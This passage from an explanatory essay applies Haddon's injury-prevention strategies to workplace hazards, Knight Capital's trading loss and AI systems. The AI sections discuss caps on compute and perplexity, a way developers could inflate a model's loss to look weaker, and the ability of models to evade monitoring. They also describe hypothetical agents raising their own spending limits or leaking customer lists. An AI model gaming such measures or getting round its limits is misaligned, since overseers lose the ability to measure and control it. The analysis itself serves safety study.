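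Airbags still saved far more people than they killed. Kahane credits them with saving 2,473 lives in 2002. But some of the children killed by airbags were in minor crashes they would otherwise have survived, and the benefit went mainly to adults. Someone following Haddon's rule of choosing measures by their effect on total losses would have approved the airbag and missed this problem.

The Safety Institute of Australia credits belts and gentler bags for the absence of such deaths in Australia, but the comparison with the United States is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The United States had about fifteen times as many people, so at the American rate Australia would have had about eleven such deaths, and zero would be very unlikely by chance. If passenger airbags were only a fifth as common in Australia, however, the expected number falls to about two, and zero would happen by chance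 about one time in ten. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the belts from that of the gentler bags.

Both remedies were on Haddon's list. Manufacturers reduced the amount of energy by redesigning the bags for 1998 and 1999, and parents could separate the child from the bag by using the back seat. Kahane wrote that riding there, correctly restrained, eliminates the risk to children of 12 and under. But parents have to do this on every trip, so a device meant to work without anyone's help had come to depend on people following advice.

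### Energy in 505 injury reports

Road researchers can compare thousands of deaths in nearly identical cars, while workplace researchers have fewer deaths to study and much more varied hazards. In American construction and electricity supply, the rate of recorded injuries has fallen while the death rate has levelled off. One possible reason is that most cuts and sprains come from different hazards than deaths do. If so, a company can reduce its injury count for years without making a death any less likely.

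*Energy-based safety risk assessment* (Hallowell, Alexander and Gambatese, 2017) tested whether the amount of energy in a hazard predicts the severity of an injury. The team collected more than 500 injury reports from national databases and private companies. In each report, they separated what an observer could have seen before the accident, such as the height of a platform or the weight of a load, from the description of the injury. They estimated the energy from the pre-accident details alone, compared it with the severity of the injury, and found that energy was a strong predictor. The same team's pilot study, *Energy-based safety risk management* (Alexander, Hallowell and Gambatese, 2015), had suggested the same relationship using 40 company injury reports and a sample of government investigations of deaths.

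The Construction Industry Institute's *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities*, a 2016 summary of what appears to be the same data, covers 505 cases. Of these, 55 needed first aid, 113 needed medical treatment, 280 led to lost work time and 57 were fatal. Very few of the fatal or near-fatal cases involved low energy.

*High-Energy Control Assessments (HECA)* (Hallowell and Oguz Erkal, 2024), a guide for American electricity companies, uses these results to define three energy bands. For scale, 1,500 joules is the energy of 153 kilograms falling one metre, since a mass *m* at height *h* carries energy *mgh*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared.

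| Energy | Most likely injury, according to the guide | Fall of an 80 kg worker | Fall of a 10 kg toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 joules | First aid | Under 0.6 m | Under 5 m |
| 500 to 1,500 joules | Medical treatment or lost work time | 0.6 to 1.9 m | 5 to 15 m |
| Over 1,500 joules | Serious injury or death | Over 1.9 m | Over 15 m |

The last column shows a weakness of the bands. A toolbox that falls ten metres lands with 980 joules, which puts it in the middle band, but it could easily kill somebody if a corner hit their head. Hallowell and colleagues also tried dividing the energy by the area of contact, which predicted severity well too but took much more calculation.

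The threshold for high energy has changed. The Construction Industry Institute set it at 1,500 foot-pounds (2,034 joules), while the 2024 guide gives it as 1,500 joules in one place and 500 foot-pounds (678 joules) in another. The guide's standard example of a high-energy hazard is a four-foot fall, which involves only about 810 joules for a 150-pound worker. A worker would have to weigh about 275 pounds (125 kilograms) to reach 1,500 joules. Setting the threshold low is a reasonable precaution, but it makes 1,500 joules a convention, not a fact about the human body.

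Joules are a poor measure of the danger of electric shock. By the guide's formula, a worker who touches a 220-volt wire for two seconds receives about 65 joules, which the guide classifies as low energy. Yet its list of high-energy hazards includes anything at 50 volts or more. The list is safer to use, because a small current can stop the heart. The Therac-25's overdoses also involved little energy, so anyone who applied one energy threshold to every hazard would miss both dangers.

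The bands also go further than the data can support. The researchers took injuries of each severity and looked at how much energy had been present, but the bands give the probable severity of an injury for a given amount of energy. That probability depends on how common each kind of injury is, and the sample contained about as many deaths as first-aid cases. Real workplaces have far more first-aid cases than deaths. The firms studied by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026) recorded 4,992 first-aid cases in 22 months and 106 injuries that were fatal, nearly fatal or permanent.

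Suppose that 80 per cent of serious injuries and 5 per cent of first-aid cases involve more than 1,500 joules. These firms would then have had about 85 serious injuries and 250 first-aid cases above that threshold. Even at high energy, first-aid cases would outnumber serious injuries by about three to one. But serious injuries would make up a quarter of the cases above the threshold and less than half a per cent of those below it, which is still a very good reason to deal with high-energy hazards first.

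### Direct controls and the assessment score

Once an observer has found the high-energy hazards, the next step is to check what protects people from them. Hallowell and Oguz Erkal count a safeguard as a *direct control* only if it meets three conditions:

- it is aimed at that particular source of energy;
- it removes the energy or brings the exposure below the threshold, when people install and use it properly;
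- it still works when someone makes a mistake during the job.

A locked-off power supply and a harness tied to a sound anchor both qualify. Training and warning signs do not, because they fail when somebody forgets or isn't looking. The third condition doesn't cover mistakes in installing the control, because no safeguard could meet it if it did.

The *high-energy control assessment score*, which *Moving Beyond TRIR* (2023) introduced, is the share of high-energy hazards that have a direct control:

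score = controlled hazards / (controlled hazards + uncontrolled hazards)

Suppose an observer visits a crew laying a pipe in a trench.

| High-energy hazard | Safeguard | Direct control? |
|---|---|---|
| Trench walls two metres high | Steel supports | Yes |
| Pipe hanging from a crane | Workers told to keep clear | No |
| Excavator moving near people on foot | A colleague keeping watch | No |
| 400-volt cable | Switched off, tested and locked | Yes |

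The score is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50 per cent. If one panel of the trench supports is missing, the rules treat that hazard as uncontrolled and the score drops to 25 per cent.

The score works badly for Haddon's first strategy. If an engineer reroutes the pipe so that the crew never goes near the cable, the cable comes off the list. One of the three remaining hazards is controlled, so the score falls from 50 to 33 per cent although the job has become safer. The score also gives each hazard equal weight, whether it exceeds the threshold slightly or fifty times.

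A high score also does not mean that the possible harm is small. A harness limits how far a worker can fall, whatever caused the fall, but the blade behind a machine guard is just as dangerous if the guard comes off. Both count as direct controls because the definition covers only exposure while the control is in place.

Hallowell and Oguz Erkal want companies to use the score for learning, not for comparing themselves with others, because managers with a target to meet may cheat by sending observers to the best crews. One proposed defence is to reject scores above 90 per cent when they make up more than 5 per cent of a month's data. That would discourage cherry-picking, but it would also penalise a company that really did control nearly everything.

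### Thirty-one firms

Bayona and colleagues asked whether firms with higher scores later have fewer serious injuries. They recruited 31 construction and utility firms in the United States and Canada. Each firm's safety staff took a one-day course and watched crews over three months in 2024. They assessed hazards 560 times and used a checklist to rate 439 of the short safety meetings crews hold before a job. The firms supplied injury records for the 18 months before the visits and the four months after. In total, the firms' workers put in 361 million hours, and four workers died.

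The average score was 54 per cent, and firms' scores ranged from 17 to 92. The researchers dropped firms whose observers agreed poorly with one another and three firms with extreme results, so most of the analysis uses 23 firms or fewer. When a researcher and a company observer assessed the same task, their scores had a correlation of 0.68, which is decent agreement, but the scores were far from interchangeable.

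| Comparison between firms | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of safety meetings and score | Score 0.5 points higher for each extra point of quality |
| Past injury rate and score | Score 3.8 points lower for each extra recordable injury per 200,000 hours |
| Score and overall injury rate | No clear relationship |
| Score and serious injuries in the next four months | 3% fewer for each extra point |
| Score and injuries leading to a job transfer or restricted work in the next four months | 4% more for each extra point |
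| Quality of safety meetings and serious injuries in the next four months | 7% more for each extra point |

The fourth result, a 3 per cent reduction in serious injuries per point, is the most important. A firm that scored 60 instead of 50 would expect 26 per cent fewer serious injuries (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Given the margin of error, the true reduction for ten points could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 45 per cent.

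The result for serious injuries rests on few events. If the 106 serious injuries were spread evenly over the 22 months, only about 19 happened in the four months after the visits. On the same assumption, those four months would account for fewer than one of the four deaths, so the study's finding that deaths fall by 8 per cent for each point deserves almost no weight. The researchers also ran twelve such tests on later injuries, and a standard correction for running that many would require a much stronger result than the one for serious injuries.

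The results in the last two rows of the table are the opposite of what was expected. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with better meetings also report serious injuries more fully. That is plausible, but differences in reporting could then also distort the result they rely on. The increase in job transfers is statistically much stronger than the fall in serious injuries. Perhaps well-run firms find lighter work for injured people instead of sending them home. If so, the score partly measures how well a firm is run, and good management could reduce serious injuries in many ways besides direct controls.

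The type of firm may matter even more. Utilities scored about 22 points higher than construction contractors, and the model for later injuries adjusted for hours worked but not for type of firm. At 3 per cent fewer serious injuries per point, a 22-point difference corresponds to about half as many serious injuries. If the work utilities do causes half as many serious injuries, that alone could produce an association of roughly the size the study found.

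Bayona and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and that a good safety record could lead to more controls rather than the reverse. Firms with fewer past injuries did have higher scores, as one would expect if some firms were safer all along. Kahane's percentages are more reliable because they come from comparing the same model of car before and after a change.

Hallowell, an author of the 2026 study, also helped to set the energy bands, define direct controls and design the score. The study recruited its firms through the research alliance at the University of Colorado Boulder that developed the score. These ties do not make the result wrong, and few outsiders could have persuaded 31 firms to hand over their injury records. But people with no stake in the score should repeat the analysis, because choices such as which firms to drop and which model to prefer can change a result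 this fragile. In 2024, Hallowell and Oguz Erkal wrote that a simpler check, in which companies visit one another to compare their scoring, had not yet begun.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning half the firms to start using the score at once and the others to start later. To detect a 26 per cent fall in serious injuries by the usual standards for such trials, they would need to record about 350 serious injuries. At the rate in this study, that would take all 31 firms about six years, and longer if injuries cluster in a few firms. The trial would also show whether scoring crews gets companies to use direct controls more often.

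## What the strategies need when the harm is not done by energy

In crashes and falls, energy does the damage, and engineers can measure it. But Haddon claimed in a 1973 paper that his strategies also fit pollutants, drugs and microorganisms, and one of the paper's four worked cases was damage to the White House by a mob. Runyan and Baker recommend the strategies for almost any public health problem, including cigarettes.

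The claim is easy to accept for pollutants and drugs. Lead dust in a factory can be weighed, does more harm the more people take in, and reaches them through the air. Engineers can use less lead, enclose the process or fit filters, much as they would insulate a source of heat. Microorganisms are a harder case because they multiply, and a mob is harder still because its members want to do damage and can change their plans.

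### Harmful agents with purposes

In Haddon's terms, the rioters are vectors, and the bricks and fire they bring carry the energy. Physical limits on that energy apply whatever the rioters intend. Someone who can throw a brick 40 metres cannot break a window 100 metres away. A fence is less dependable, because people who want to get past it can bring a ladder or find another route. In September 1994 a man flew a stolen light aircraft over the White House fence and crashed it on the lawn.

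The following year, after a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, the authorities closed the street in front of the White House to vehicles. Distance protects against a bomb no matter who brings it, because the blast weakens as it spreads. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so doubling the distance offsets eight times as much explosive. An attacker could still destroy the building, but would need a much larger bomb.

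Purposes also change what a failure rate means. Suppose a barrier fails once in 100 tries. A falling rock tests it once. Someone who can try 500 times without anyone stopping them will get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

An attacker who learns from each attempt will need fewer attempts to get past a barrier. Adding a second barrier helps less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates, because the attacker can wait for a day when both are not working.

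### Lists and tested measures

Later writers have used Haddon's work to plan for deliberate harm. Yan and Yu (2019), in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, studied bombings in underground railways. They found 111 attacks between 1970 and 2017 in a terrorism database. Nine experts from a Chinese military medical academy then filled in Haddon's matrix, including each factor that more than half of them approved. Their entries include first-aid kits, reliable communications, the distribution of hospitals along the lines, and the determination of the terrorists.

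In the database, nine suicide attacks, the earliest in 2004, killed 136 people, or about 15 each. The other 102 attacks killed 114, little more than one each. A planner who relied on the record up to 2003 would probably have prepared for too few casualties, because the attackers later changed their method.

The Northwest Portland Area Indian Health Board (NPAIHB) has a similar matrix for violence at work that includes metal detectors, bulletproof shields and training in conflict resolution. The board puts the assailant in the same column as the weapon, while Yan and Yu put the terrorists in the same column as the medical staff. The columns come from the study of infections, and none is an obvious place for someone who plans the harm.

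Both matrices list things to consider, but neither comes with a test of whether any entry saves lives. *An Injury Prevention Perspective on the Childhood Obesity Epidemic* (Pollack, 2009) recommends the ten strategies to people who want more children to walk or cycle to school. Its suggestions, which include slower traffic, footbridges and helmets, also come without such a test. Some of these measures have good evidence behind them, but it comes from studies of the measures themselves and doesn't depend on Haddon's list.

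Better evidence about purposeful harm comes from the change in Britain's household gas supply. In 1963 the gas in British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for more than 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then switched to less poisonous gas, and eventually to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. They did this mainly because it was cheaper, not for safety. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that yearly suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

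If everyone had turned to another method, the total would hardly have changed. Other things also changed in those twelve years, so the gas may not explain the whole fall. But the fall is good evidence that removing a harmful agent can save lives even when substitutes exist, because many people don't look for one. An attacker who has months to prepare may be more likely to look for one than a person in a crisis.

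### Six conditions

Haddon's strategies work well against hot water because it meets several conditions, each of which some of the ten strategies depend on. People know in advance that heat is the danger, they can measure it with a thermometer, and experiments have shown how much of it burns skin. The water comes out of a tap that someone can fit with a valve. It does not get hotter on the way to the bath, and it does not switch to another tap when one is fitted with a valve.

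| Condition | Strategies that depend on it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can identify the harmful agent before the event | 1 to 8 | An unknown side effect of a drug |
| Someone can measure its amount | 2 (amount), 4 (rate or spread), partly 6 (barrier) | Bullying at work |
| Its amount or strength has a known relation to the harm | 2, 4, 7 (qualities), 8 (resistance) | A stolen password |
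| It follows a path that something can block | 3 (release), 5 (separation), 6 | A rumour |
| Nothing multiplies it on the way | 2, 4, 6, partly 5 | Bacteria in food |
| Nobody looks for a way round the measure | 1 to 8 | A burglary |

The last two strategies, countering the damage and repairing it, do not strictly need any of the six. A surgeon, for example, can close a wound without knowing what made it. But both strategies work only if somebody notices the damage in time and people can undo it.

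Harm can begin at a threshold dose or rise gradually with the dose. Intent doesn't change a threshold, so a thick enough window withstands both hail and bricks. If nobody knows how harm depends on dose, people can still reduce the dose, but they cannot tell whether they have reduced it enough.

Even the strategy of never creating the hazard can fail if people look for a way round it. If one laboratory decides not to make a poison, another may make it or something similar. As with replacing diesel forklifts, the decision rules out harm from one source but not from its substitutes.

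#### Why copying matters so much

Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of a harmful agent. If the agent is chlorine, the people behind the filter breathe in about a hundredth of the dose. If it is a kind of bacteria that doubles every 20 minutes in warm food, the remaining 1 per cent needs fewer than seven doublings to make up the loss:

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

A filter that limits the harm from a gas may only delay the harm from bacteria, because the few that get through can multiply. Haddon was right that his strategies fit microorganisms, but two of them become more valuable against hazards that multiply. One is preventing release, since a single escape can start an outbreak. The other is making the target resistant, since vaccination still protects a person, within limits, as a virus spreads.

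#### Why information is different

Information poses the same problem as bacteria, and a worse one. Hot water is limited in quantity and loses heat when it scalds someone, but a door code remains usable after someone reads it, and copying it takes almost no effort. Once the code has been copied, locking the original in a safe doesn't prevent people from reading the copies.

The worse problem is that the amount of information has no consistent relation to the harm. A four-digit code contains about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), and it may open a bicycle lock or a cabinet full of morphine. A novel contains millions of bits and normally harms nobody. The effect also depends on who reads the code. It is useless to someone who doesn't know what it opens, and it adds nothing for someone who already knew it. A limit of ten bits would block the code, but it would also block nearly every harmless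 sentence.

### Training compute as a cap

Leveson points out that software acts through commands and information, so anyone who wants to limit harm from AI has no obvious quantity to limit. Two candidates are the computing power used to build a system and how accurately it predicts text.

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages.

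Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Exceeding that figure triggers extra duties, not a ban, but a regulator could use the same measure as a cap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws on advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that more capable systems come from more pretraining. Developers had already begun to use other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

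The compute needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. If it falls to a third of its previous level each year, a fixed cap on compute allows the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years.

A cap on training compute also doesn't limit what happens after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute while working. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a trained model at once. Training compute measures the effort that went into making a model, so it has some relation to what the model can do. But capping it to prevent harm is a little like trying to prevent stabbings by limiting the energy used to forge knives.

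### Perplexity as a cap

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gave the probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next each time, then

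perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is called the *loss*. Better models have lower perplexity and loss, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Under the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

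Perplexity is a better candidate than compute in one respect. If a developer finds a way for a model to learn more from the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls even though its compute is unchanged. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself.

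#### Kaplan's three objections

Loss measures only pretraining, so it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

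OpenAI's own graph supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that how OpenAI took its measurements may have affected the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, and wants companies to publish their perplexity figures regardless.

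Kaplan next objects that developers could easily make the number look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a developer adjusts a model so that it gives the word "the" a thousandth of its proper probability, and that "the" makes up 5 per cent of the text. This adds a little less than 0.05 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.35 to the loss, because the other words become more likely, and raises perplexity by about a third. The developer can reverse the adjustment whenever it uses the model. An inspector would catch something this crude, but there may be subtler ways. Even honest companies would find it hard to compare results, since their models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data.

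A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and according to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make a harmful event more likely while appearing to make it less likely.

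Kaplan is not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and would also have to follow a limit. He does not reject shared limits, however. He suggests tracking loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

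#### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It used 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent.

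So a limit might at most halve the speed of progress. If a dangerous ability appears 30 points above today's best model, it would arrive in about 2.3 years without the limit and 4.3 years with it. Those two extra years could be very valuable if people used them to improve safeguards. But the limit would only delay the ability, whereas setting a water heater to 49°C keeps the water from reaching 60°C.

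Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, or to a world with a limit in force. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into the methods it still allows, so progress could be faster than the estimate implies.

#### The missing table

These objections matter less if other measurements fill the gaps, as Pachocki and Kaplan both propose. But even with a better measure of ability, we would still need a table relating dose to harm, like the one Moritz and Henriques produced for hot water. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Even with such a prediction, the harm would depend on what people let the model do and who was using it. For example, a very capable model that only plays chess may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that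 controls a chemical plant.

The limits Pachocki describes are therefore closer to a rule that nobody may build a bigger boiler until inspectors have learned to test it. Such a rule can be sensible and may prevent many explosions, but it limits the size of an explosion only if somebody knows how the boiler's size relates to the damage and can stop people from getting the same pressure some other way.

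### Three verdicts

The six conditions let us judge each of Haddon's strategies when an AI system is the source of the harm. There are three possible verdicts.

A strategy **carries over as a bound** if it sets an upper limit on the harm, whatever caused the event. Somebody must be able to state the limit in advance, in units with a known relation to the harm, such as degrees or money. The limit must also hold if the AI system, or a person using it, tries to get around it. An instruction to the AI system alone does not qualify, because the same fault that leads the system to cause harm may lead it to ignore the instruction.

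A strategy **carries over only as likelihood reduction** when it makes serious harm rarer or later but leaves the worst case as bad as before. Examples are the fence around the White House and caps on compute and perplexity. Rescue and repair usually belong here too, because they make a severe final outcome less common, but nobody can promise in advance that help will arrive in time.

A strategy **does not carry over** when a condition it needs is missing, so it has nothing to act on or makes no practical difference. For example, slowing the release of energy can save a life, but reading out a stolen door code at half speed doesn't protect anyone.

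Whether a strategy works depends on the setting. Limiting what an AI agent can spend and limiting how much text it can write both reduce an amount, but only the spending limit caps the harm, because every pound lost counts the same, while a single line of text may do nothing or may unlock the morphine cabinet. Whether a strategy works also depends on how people carry it out, since a spending limit doesn't cap the loss if the agent can raise it.

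## Applying the ten strategies to actions taken by AI systems

An automated car injures people the same way any other car does. At 30 miles an hour it has the same kinetic energy whether a person or a program is steering, so the strategies that limit crash forces still work. If a delivery vehicle's motor cannot drive it faster than 15 miles an hour, it carries at most a quarter of the energy it would have at 30, whatever its software does. The limit has to be in the motor, because a limit in the driving software can fail along with that software.

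Automation changes how crashes happen. In *Safety at the edge*, Ryerson, Long and colleagues (2020) considered vehicles that drive themselves with nobody ready to take over. Designers specify the conditions in which such a vehicle can drive safely, such as certain roads or kinds of weather. Ryerson and colleagues worried about the conditions that designers fail to imagine. They cite an early comparison in which cars with antilock brakes were 24 per cent more likely than the same models without them to be in crashes that killed their own occupants. Some drivers handled the brakes badly because they didn't know them, and those who were familiar with them took more risks.

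Ryerson and colleagues combined Haddon's matrix with Reason's Swiss cheese model. Their grid keeps the periods before, during and after a crash, but replaces Haddon's columns with six layers: the human, the vehicle's software, its hardware, the communications network, the roads and the social environment. Each cell lists possible measures. A missing measure is a hole in that layer, which a measure in another layer may cover. They wanted engineers to use the grid to think up test scenarios, and offered no data on whether it prevents crashes. The grid also doesn't show whether the layers are independent, and one faulty software update could make holes in several of them.

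Later writers have used the same tools to explain incidents. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research company TRL, mentions the Haddon matrix as one technique for analysing them. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) combines the Swiss cheese model with MORT to list the causes of one collision. Neither exercise can show that the combined grid saves lives, which would take something like Kahane's comparisons of the same car before and after a change.

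### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

When software moves money, there is no energy to limit, but people can still measure how much money it moves. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. Like an AI agent, the program acted much faster than anyone could follow, though it was not AI.

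*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On that server, the setting meant to turn on the new code turned on the old code instead. The old code no longer kept track of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

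A loss of this kind is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time until somebody or something stops it:

*L* = *r* × *t*

Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute on average. At that rate, an earlier halt would have had these results:

| Time until the halt | Loss |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $460 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 1 second | $170,000 |

The smaller figures are probably too high, because buying fewer unwanted shares would have moved prices less. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

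Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Senior staff watched the account grow on a screen that did not display its limit. They tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well and increased *r*.

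The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Acting on the 97 automatic emails about the fault, sent before the market opened, could also have prevented it. Either step would have dealt with this particular cause, but a working limit on the whole firm's positions would also have covered an earlier accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, and it responded by changing the system involved. According to the SEC, Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

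### Leaving out the ability or the tool

When an AI agent acts through software, the harmful agent is the action itself, such as a payment, a deletion or a command sent to another computer. Haddon's strategies then correspond to measures like these:

| Strategy | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent creation | Leave a dangerous skill out of training, or give the AI agent no payment tool |
| 2. Reduce the amount | Spending limits and narrow permissions |
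| 3. Prevent release | Restrict who can use the model |
| 4. Change the rate | Limit the number of actions per hour |
| 5. Separate | Test the model on computers cut off from the internet |
| 6. Barrier | Software that blocks dangerous actions |
| 7. Change qualities | Train the model to be less reckless |
| 8. Make the target resistant | Fix flaws in the software it could attack |
| 9. Counter the damage | Notice the harm and stop the AI agent |
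| 10. Repair | Backups and rollback |

The Chinese company Moonshot tried the first strategy on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material included (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

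The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. This matters little to an attacker who can choose among several flaws. If an attacker has three to try, and success on one does not depend on success on another, the chance that the released model can exploit at least one is

1 − 0.19³ ≈ 0.993

compared with 0.999 for the version without the cuts. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, including on the material that Moonshot took out. Removing the material was still worthwhile if it cost the model little elsewhere, but it **carries over only as likelihood reduction**.

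Withholding a tool from an AI agent is more reliable than withholding a skill. An agent with no connection to a shop's payment system cannot send a payment, however capable it is. This version of the strategy **carries over as a bound**, limiting the agent's payments to zero until somebody connects it to the system. The drawback is that the agent can't do any job that involves paying people.

### Limiting what an AI agent can spend or reach

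Most companies that use AI agents have to decide how much to let them do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its job requires. According to TechInformed, the centre also advises organisations to decide who approves the system's access, and who can stop the system, before connecting it to real data.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that pays refunds. The shop's bank rejects any refund above £100, and any refund that would take the day's total above £2,000. An accountant looks through the refunds every Monday at nine in the morning. A fault that begins just after one check can use up the allowance on eight calendar dates before the next check, because it gets part of both Mondays. The worst loss from refunds is therefore

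8 × £2,000 = £16,000

If the bank counts the total over any 24 hours instead of a calendar day, the worst loss falls to £14,000. That maximum is the same whether a customer tricks the AI agent, a bug makes it repeat itself or something happens that nobody at the shop foresaw.

| Limits in force | Worst loss between weekly checks |
|---|---|
| £100 per refund only, at one refund a second | About £60 million, or whatever the account holds |
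| £2,000 per day only | £16,000 |
| Both limits | £16,000 |
| Both, paid from an account that staff top up to £5,000 each Monday | £5,000 |

The limit on each refund does little by itself to restrain an AI agent that can issue many refunds quickly. It does help with smaller errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that would turn a £25 refund into one of £2,500. The small account limits the total loss, much as the 10 kg cylinder limits how much chlorine can escape, because the agent cannot pay out more than the account holds.

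These figures hold only if the bank enforces the limits, as Knight's unconnected $2 million limit shows. The AI agent must not be able to raise the limits or top up the account. The daily limit also has to apply to the shop's account rather than to each copy of the AI agent, or ten copies could pay out ten times as much. The drawback is that if customers are owed £3,000 on a busy day after Christmas, some of them will have to wait.

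Suppose the same AI agent emails the list of all 50,000 customers to a stranger. It needs access to customer records to find people's orders, and it has paid out nothing, so neither limit applies. The shop still can't lose more than £16,000 in refunds between checks, but that figure doesn't include the harm from sharing the list.

Narrowing the AI agent's permissions would help. If it can open only the record of the customer it is dealing with, and it handles 200 customers a day, it can leak at most 200 records a day. This limits the number of records leaked but not the harm, because a single address could lead a violent former partner to someone's door. When applied to AI systems, the strategy of reducing the amount therefore limits harm only if each unit counted does a known amount of harm.

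### Keeping a powerful model among a few users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on the programme, reports about 50 partners.

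The restriction failed in a small way on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of a security company, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

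Restricting access still kept the model from millions of people, some of whom would have misused it. Anthropic could also cut off users who reached the model on a company's servers, which Moonshot cannot do to people who have downloaded its weights. But anyone who gets access can use the model's full abilities, just as a mine roof falls with its full weight if the bolts fail. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. Applied to AI, preventing release only makes harm less likely, and in this case only for a limited time.

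### Slowing an AI agent down

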